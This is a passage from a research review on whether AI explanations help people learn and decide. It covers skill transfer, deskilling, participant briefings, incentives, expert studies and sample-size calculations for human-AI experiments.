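In another experiment, the researchers compared their simple classifier, which was 86% accurate, with BERT, a neural language model that was 91% accurate. People did better with highlights and tutorials based on the simple classifier, even though it was less accurate. But the highlights stayed on the screen during the test, so this result doesn't separate what people had learned from the help they were getting.

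### Rules that help and rules that harm

One sentence can state a rule that would take many examples to convey, but people have to remember the rule and carry it out. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested rules that a program had learned for a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players claimed territories on three islands and won by holding a whole island or three of the same resource, which correspond to the lines in the original game. They needed the disguise because most adults already play noughts and crosses too well to learn much more.

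Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on 9, and were then tested on rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. After each practice move, everyone saw which of two moves was correct. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. The design therefore separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of practising with answers.

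The rules were about positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves. A "pair" is two of a player's pieces in a winning line whose third place is empty.

| Position | Rule for choosing a move | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while leaving the opponent none | Better than answers only (p = .028) |
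| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it and leaves a position winnable in two moves | Performance fell (p = .005) |

The results come from 58 online workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. A smaller experiment with students had too few people to confirm or contradict these results.

Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps only within a "cognitive window". Applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem directly, which rules out the one-move rule. It also has to be short enough to learn. They measure this by the number of rules a learner would have to search through, which grows as

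mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of available clause templates, p the number of basic concepts, and j the number of conditions per clause. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, there are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, but about 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move rule. The online workers' own descriptions of their strategies suggested that they could handle about two clauses. The researchers attribute the harm to people learning only part of the longer rule.

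That limit is tentative because the researchers estimated it from the same participants whose results it is meant to explain. The harm is still an important finding, because the rule made people play worse even though it was correct.

Teaching a long rule in stages may help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to sort objects by weight. People did better if they learned to merge two sorted rows before they learned to sort than if they learned in the opposite order. Those who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies more successfully.

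### Contrasting a likely mistake with the right answer

A teacher who knows what a student is likely to get wrong can address that mistake directly. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that does this for people choosing exercises for fictional clients. One client, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retiree who gets little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

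The system works in four steps:

1. A model of the task picks the best exercise for her, pilates.
2. A model trained on earlier participants' choices predicts what people would pick, resistance training.
3. The system finds the respects in which pilates suits her better or worse.
4. A language model writes this up: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

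An ordinary explanation instead lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and usually done indoors in a group. Most of that would not correct someone who had chosen resistance training, which is also done indoors.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group had no AI, and one saw ordinary explanations. The other three saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random exercise, or the choice the participant had just made. Contrasts with the predicted choice improved people's later unaided decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate.

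Contrasts with the predicted choice did not differ significantly from contrasts with people's own choices, and their advantage over random contrasts was only marginally significant. The evidence that predicting the right mistake helps is therefore weaker than the evidence that contrasts teach more than ordinary explanations. People who received a contrast with the predicted choice felt more competent and autonomous than those whose own choice the AI criticised, which may matter if they are free to stop using the system.

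These results seem to conflict with the meal experiments, where Gajos and Mamykina also wrote their explanations as contrasts, but people learned nothing extra from them when the AI recommended an answer. One possible reason for the difference is that the meal questions had only two options, so explaining why one was right also covered the other. In the exercise task, people chose from seven options, and the system drew their attention to a specific mistake.

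### Learning from a model that plays better than people

In all these experiments, a human expert could have taught the same material. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for knowledge that no expert yet had. It studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

They represented a concept as a vector v in the network's internal activations and searched for the simplest one that fitted a set of positions and planned moves:

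minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to the constraints that define the concept

Minimising the sum of absolute values ‖v‖₁ favours vectors with few non-zero entries, so each concept contains little irrelevant information. The researchers then kept only concepts that were missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. This second filter resembles the earlier tests with machine students, but these researchers then tested people too.

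Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where they are attacking, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. All four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's moves more often on the second attempt.

The study compared four grandmasters before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of learning the concepts from the effect of practicing on hard positions. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in games. It suggests that experts can learn from well-chosen examples without a written explanation, though few learners can see what a set of positions has in common as well as a grandmaster can.

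### Skill loss when AI does the work

Other studies have examined whether AI help weakens people's skills, but they tested access to AI in general, not explanations of its predictions, so they can't show whether explanations cause or prevent the problem. It also matters whether people lose a skill they had or fail to gain one. The skilling effect would be negative in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

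Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to study learning. Each puzzle gave five clues for putting six objects in order. The 124 participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which all but a control group could ask an AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. Everyone saw the solution after each puzzle.

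| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Increase in correctly placed objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle in the last phase | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

All three groups improved, so the results don't show a loss of existing skill. The group with cheap help improved by a third less than the group without AI, but the difference could be due to chance (one-sided p < .10). In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had previously received cheap help were significantly slower. This is the best evidence of harm in the study because the researchers assigned the price of help at random.

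Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on how people used the help. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement after controlling for initial ability. But people chose how long to think, so those who thought longer may have been more motivated and might have learned more anyway.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to make people think more before asking a language-model assistant for help. 704 people practised ten fraction problems with the assistant, then solved six new ones alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only if asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Some participants also got feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice.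 Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

| Group | Right in practice | Problems with a complete answer requested | Right on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 78% | 10% | 64% |

Access to the assistant raised practice scores by 9 points but did not significantly change test scores. The interval for the test comparison is wide, so it doesn't rule out a harmful effect.

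Feedback reduced requests for complete answers and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 51% compared with AI without feedback (95% interval from 2% lower to 133% higher). The increase in odds was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. People who got feedback did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so feedback may have prevented some harm without making practice with the assistant more effective than practice with the solutions alone. The points did not significantly change test scores.

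The researchers contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT, scored higher during practice, and did worse on a later exam. Most practice conversations there included a request for a solution, whereas fewer than 40% of people with unmodified access to the fraction assistant ever asked for a complete answer. Having to ask explicitly may itself have protected these people from doing worse later.

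The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres. After doctors began to use AI routinely, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. It also lists several objections:

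- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent on the part of the examination in which they search for adenomas.
- It covered only 19 doctors.
- The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline.

The difference between patients could explain the whole fall. Suppose doctors always detect adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them. If the share of patients with adenomas fell from 35.5% to 28%, the detection rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% without any loss of skill. A randomised trial could settle this by assigning some doctors to work with AI for several months and others without it, then testing both groups without AI on similar patients.

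Other technologies have had mixed effects on people's skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that automation in aircraft has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose failures. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving.

### Transfer, retention and the model's mistakes

Testing people on new cases can rule out memorised answers without showing that they have learned more than a narrow skill. The fraction test used new numbers but the same operations, and the island game reused positions after turning them round. Someone who has learned that "Chicago" suggests a fake review may do well on other reviews of the same 20 hotels but badly on reviews of New York hotels, where, as Lai and colleagues point out, a genuine guest might mention Chicago as a comparison. To measure transfer,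 researchers could teach people with reviews from one city and test them with reviews from another.

Measuring retention requires a delayed test because practice that feels harder can produce more lasting learning. People taught by one method might score 75% immediately after practice and 60% a month later, while people taught by another might score 70% and then 68%. An immediate test would favour the first method, even though the second leads to better scores a month later. Lai and colleagues may have missed a benefit of this sort. They borrowed the idea of repeating important words at intervals from research on long-term memory, but tested people in the same session. The other teaching experiments also measured only short-term learning.

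Learners may also pick up the model's mistakes. The experiments provide almost no evidence about this, because the teaching material was nearly always right. The AI made no errors in the meal and puzzle experiments, the highlights on butterflies pointed to the correct species, and the classifier happened to be right about every review in the fake-review tutorials.

To look for copied mistakes, researchers can include test cases that the model gets wrong and report them separately. Suppose that the model is wrong on 20 of 100 test cases, and that learners, now working alone, score as follows:

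| Practice | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| Answers and explanations | 78% | 40% | 70.4% |

The explanations raise people's overall accuracy by 2.4 points but lower it by 20 points on the cases where the model fails. If these learners later review the same model's outputs, they will start with the right answer on only 8 of its 20 errors, compared with 12 for people who never saw its explanations, so they will have less to add to the model's answers.

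## Participants, tasks and incentives

Most participants in the experiments on advice, checking and learning were online workers who did an unfamiliar task once for a small fee. Hospitals and factories employ people with years of practice, who face consequences when they are wrong and may work with an AI that rarely errs. Whether a result applies in such places depends on who takes part in the experiment, which cases they see, how often the AI is wrong, what the researchers tell participants and what they pay them for.

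### Who takes part, and in what

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI, with an average of 309 participants each. Twenty used novices, and 45% set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI, which lets researchers decide exactly which errors the AI makes, but these errors may not resemble those of a real model.

In a typical experiment, Alufaisan and Marusich paid 300 online workers a flat $4 each to judge either whether defendants would reoffend within two years or whether people had high incomes. Each worker judged 10 practice cases and 50 test cases. The median time for all 60 was 18 minutes, or 18 seconds per case.

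Both tasks came from popular public datasets. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed experiments from 2018 to 2021 and found that the available data often determined the task. Many researchers studied reoffending because the records were public, while few studied hiring, which also worries people but has little open data. The income data date from 1994, so Alufaisan and Marusich raised the usual threshold from $50,000 to $88,000 to account for inflation.

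The survey identifies four properties of a task that affect how far its results carry over:

- Risk: people may rely on an AI differently when a mistake could harm someone.
- Expertise: a crowd worker's response to a cancer image may say little about a radiologist's.
- Subjectivity: if the question is whether someone will like a song, accuracy is a poor measure of success.
- Source of the right answer: in some tasks people supply the correct labels, and in others the world does.

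In some tasks, such as labeling whether a review is positive, the AI is meant to emulate human judgment, and an attentive person needs little help. Any gain from the AI may just come from bored participants making fewer careless mistakes. In others, such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, the AI may have discovered patterns that people don't know. An explanation could teach people these patterns, but they will struggle to tell real patterns from coincidences in the data.

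### What participants need to know

Many papers conclude that people relied on an AI too much or too little. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call such behaviour biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer.

One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI with 80% accuracy predicts whether each flight will be delayed. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one, but the researchers never say how common delays are. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. The meaning of a "delayed" prediction then depends on the missing figure:

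| Flights delayed, out of 100 | Delayed flights predicted as delayed | Punctual flights predicted as delayed | Chance that a "delayed" prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |

People should follow the prediction in the first case and book the flight anyway in the second. Someone who doesn't know which case applies can't know what to do, so a researcher has no grounds for calling either choice a mistake. A confidence score would help only if participants knew it was the chance that this particular prediction was right, but the imaginary study describes it only as "the model's confidence in its prediction".

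Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 had tasks with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition. Another 3 did so in some conditions, 25 gave too little, and 4 were described too vaguely to tell. When studies did give enough information, it was sometimes false, most often because the AI's stated accuracy differed from its accuracy on the cases participants saw.

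By their standard, a study should specify the following and tell participants:

- which facts are uncertain and which answers they can give;
- how often each fact occurs, or enough solved examples to estimate it;
- what each item on the screen means, including any confidence score;
- how accurate the AI is on the cases they will see;
- what they gain or lose for each combination of answer and fact.

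The researchers should score answers by the same gains and losses that participants face, and compare the results with the best attainable score (the rational benchmark), which is often below 100%. If participants see the right answer after each case, they should also allow for what an ideal participant would have learned from the earlier cases.

Hullman and colleagues defend such a briefing against the objection that real doctors and travellers don't get one and rely on what they already know. Without a briefing, they argue, a study also tests whether participants' prior beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. Participants may misunderstand even a full briefing, so a finding of bias always assumes that they understood it.

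The argument limits what researchers can say about people's judgement, but comparisons between randomised groups remain valid. The fake-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, so it can't show that they were wrong to switch so rarely without explanations. It can still show that explanations made them switch more often.

### Pay and stakes

Payment tells participants which errors matter. Of the 39 studies, 14 paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers, and only 7 scored answers by the rule they used for payment. A flat fee may make people careless, but it also leaves the goal undefined. In the flight example, if both errors cost 50 cents, people should book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50%. Hullman and colleagues also give a version with these payoffs:

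| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

People should then book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Turning down a flight with a 40% chance of delay is a mistake under the first rule but a good decision under the second.

Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily make people rely on an AI more sensibly. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 online workers examine pictures of imaginary creatures for a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, with a higher accuracy target. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

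With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice significantly more often. Its median participant kept 33% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (p = .054). The bonus doesn't explain this difference, because it gave the high-stakes group more reason to depart from the AI's advice. Copying the AI would have scored 70%, enough for part of the low-stakes bonus but none of the high-stakes one.

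It is unclear, though, how much the stakes differed. The median participant in each group rated the importance of the diagnosis 5 out of 5. The bonus size, the target and the disease description also changed together, so any of them could have caused the result.

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher pay reduced overreliance. A person who works harder on a maze can find the answer and be sure of it. Johnson suggests that people looking at the creatures stayed uncertain however long they took, and deferred to the AI under pressure. If so, incentives reduce overreliance only when extra effort can reveal the right answer.

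### Professionals at work-like tasks

Two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) are among the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had at most 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They received their normal pay and had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed one.

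All participants saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 indicating a possible fault. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area. The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faulty images and accuracy on normal ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
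|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps significantly improved balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing people down, but seem to have worked differently in each. Factory workers with heatmaps followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which helped because it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. They raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions.

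The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, slightly below both groups with heatmaps. But whether the radiologists with heatmaps did better than the AI depends on how errors are weighted. Balanced accuracy gives each lesion about six times the weight of each normal X-ray, because there were 7 lesions and 43 normal X-rays. By ordinary accuracy, these radiologists scored about 79% and the AI 90%. They missed fewer lesions than the AI but raised more false alarms, and the figures imply that they did better only if a missed lesion is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody told them how to weigh the two errors, so their caution could have been sensible.

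In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps as explanations for the predictions of an AI with a systematic fault. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, who had to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw nine patient descriptions, and 226 of the clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions.

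The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps showed that the model was using signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but they did not protect clinicians from the bias.

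Senoner and colleagues suggest that their own effects were larger because clinicians who saw biased explanations trusted the AI less in general. Lower trust might explain why those clinicians benefited only slightly from the accurate AI, but it doesn't explain why they followed the biased one.

A better explanation may be that the heatmaps let people check different things. A factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. This takes little expertise, and when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. When a heatmap highlights the bones, a clinician can learn at most that the AI's prediction had a bad basis, and must still make the diagnosis from scratch. Lung lesions fall in between, because the heatmap shows where to look but a faint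 shadow may still be hard to judge.

The kinds of error also differed. An occasional false alarm on a good board looks odd to someone who knows the product, while an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia is plausible for an 80-year-old with breathing trouble. Since the tasks, errors and participants all differed, we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered most.

Other studies of specialists found little or no benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the important pixels, but the improvement from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. *Beyond AI advice*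 re-analysed data from expert dermatologists and also found that advice with explanations was no better than advice alone. Recruiting experts makes a result more relevant to their work, but it doesn't make explanations more likely to help.

In a newer trial, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*) varied the form of the explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

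| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first choice | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong first choices followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, so this group received better advice as well as more explanation. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 cases could account for more than half of the 7.2 points.

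The researchers tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. It had no significant effect in cases where the three versions were all right or all wrong, but this analysis used fewer cases and excluded some where AI support made the most difference.

Spitzer and colleagues credit the step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists spot errors. The last row supports this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. A better-controlled trial would show the same diagnosis for a case in every condition and vary only the text around it.

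### How often the AI should be wrong

To get enough AI errors to study, many researchers pick cases that raise the error rate to 25% or 50%, which changes how people behave. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) summarises earlier work in which people agreed with an AI more when they were told it was accurate and when they saw it being accurate, although one study found that the stated accuracy had no effect. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes that trust falls quickly after errors and is hard to restore. Participants who see an AI fail half the time will be wary, so an explanation that leads users of a reliable system to accept its rare mistakes could look harmless in such an experiment.

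Reweighting the results to match the real error rate corrects the mix of cases but not the wariness participants develop from seeing frequent errors. Researchers can instead keep errors rare and recruit more people, or put most of the errors near the end, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their unusual apartments, so that participants form their habits on ordinary cases. A high error rate is realistic when people's real job is to review only the outputs a model is unsure of.

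### How many people, and how many cases

Suppose that people follow an AI's advice 70% of the time, and that a researcher wants to detect a rise to 75% when explanations are added. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

At 20 cases per person, that is 63 people per group, provided that every decision is independent.

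That experiment would show whether explanations make people follow the AI more, but not whether they help people tell good advice from bad. For that, the researcher has to test an interaction, meaning whether explanations change people's response to right advice differently from their response to wrong advice. The estimate is noisier because it subtracts one effect from another, and each effect comes from only some of the cases. If q is the AI's error rate, detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 1 / [q(1 − q)] times as many decisions:

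| AI's error rate | People per group to detect a 5-point interaction |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 690 |
| 25% | about 330 |
| 50% | about 250 |

A 10-point interaction, such as following right advice 5 points more and wrong advice 5 points less, needs only a quarter as many people.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the same problem in real data. The estimated effect of explanations on correct decisions and its interaction with the AI's correctness were almost the same size (0.145 and 0.143 on the log-odds scale), but only the first was statistically significant. The standard error, a measure of an estimate's imprecision, was 0.074 for the main effect and 0.165 for the interaction. Halving a standard error requires about four times the data, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would have required (0.165 / 0.074)² ≈ 5 times as many people,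 or about 1,200 instead of 240.

Decisions are not really independent, because some people follow advice more readily than others. If two decisions by the same person have a correlation of ρ, and each person makes m decisions, the number of people needed for the main effect grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 2.9, from 63 people per group to about 180. The sample needed to test the interaction grows less, because each person sees both right and wrong advice, so a general habit of following the AI cancels out. At a 25% error rate, that test would still need about 300 people per group, and more if people also differ in how well they judge advice.

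Answers also cluster by case, and recruiting more people doesn't solve that. Senoner and colleagues' published figures imply that the factory AI was wrong on 5 of the 200 images. Workers with heatmaps overruled it in 126 of 130 judgements of those images, and workers without heatmaps in 95 of 110. This is good evidence about how workers respond to the AI's errors on those five images, but weaker evidence about how they respond to its errors in general.

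Suppose an explanation reduces overreliance by 10 points on average, but its effect varies across AI errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. With five errors in the study, this variation alone gives a standard error of 15 / √5 = 6.7 points, even with thousands of participants. With 45 errors, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

Researchers can include that many errors without lengthening anyone's session if they give each participant a different selection of cases from a large pool. Alufaisan and Marusich drew 50 cases at random for each person, which also kept the AI's accuracy close to its normal level (84% on incomes and 69% on reoffending). The analysis should then account for differences between people and between cases, as Johnson's analysis of decision times did, and let the effect of the explanation vary from case to case.
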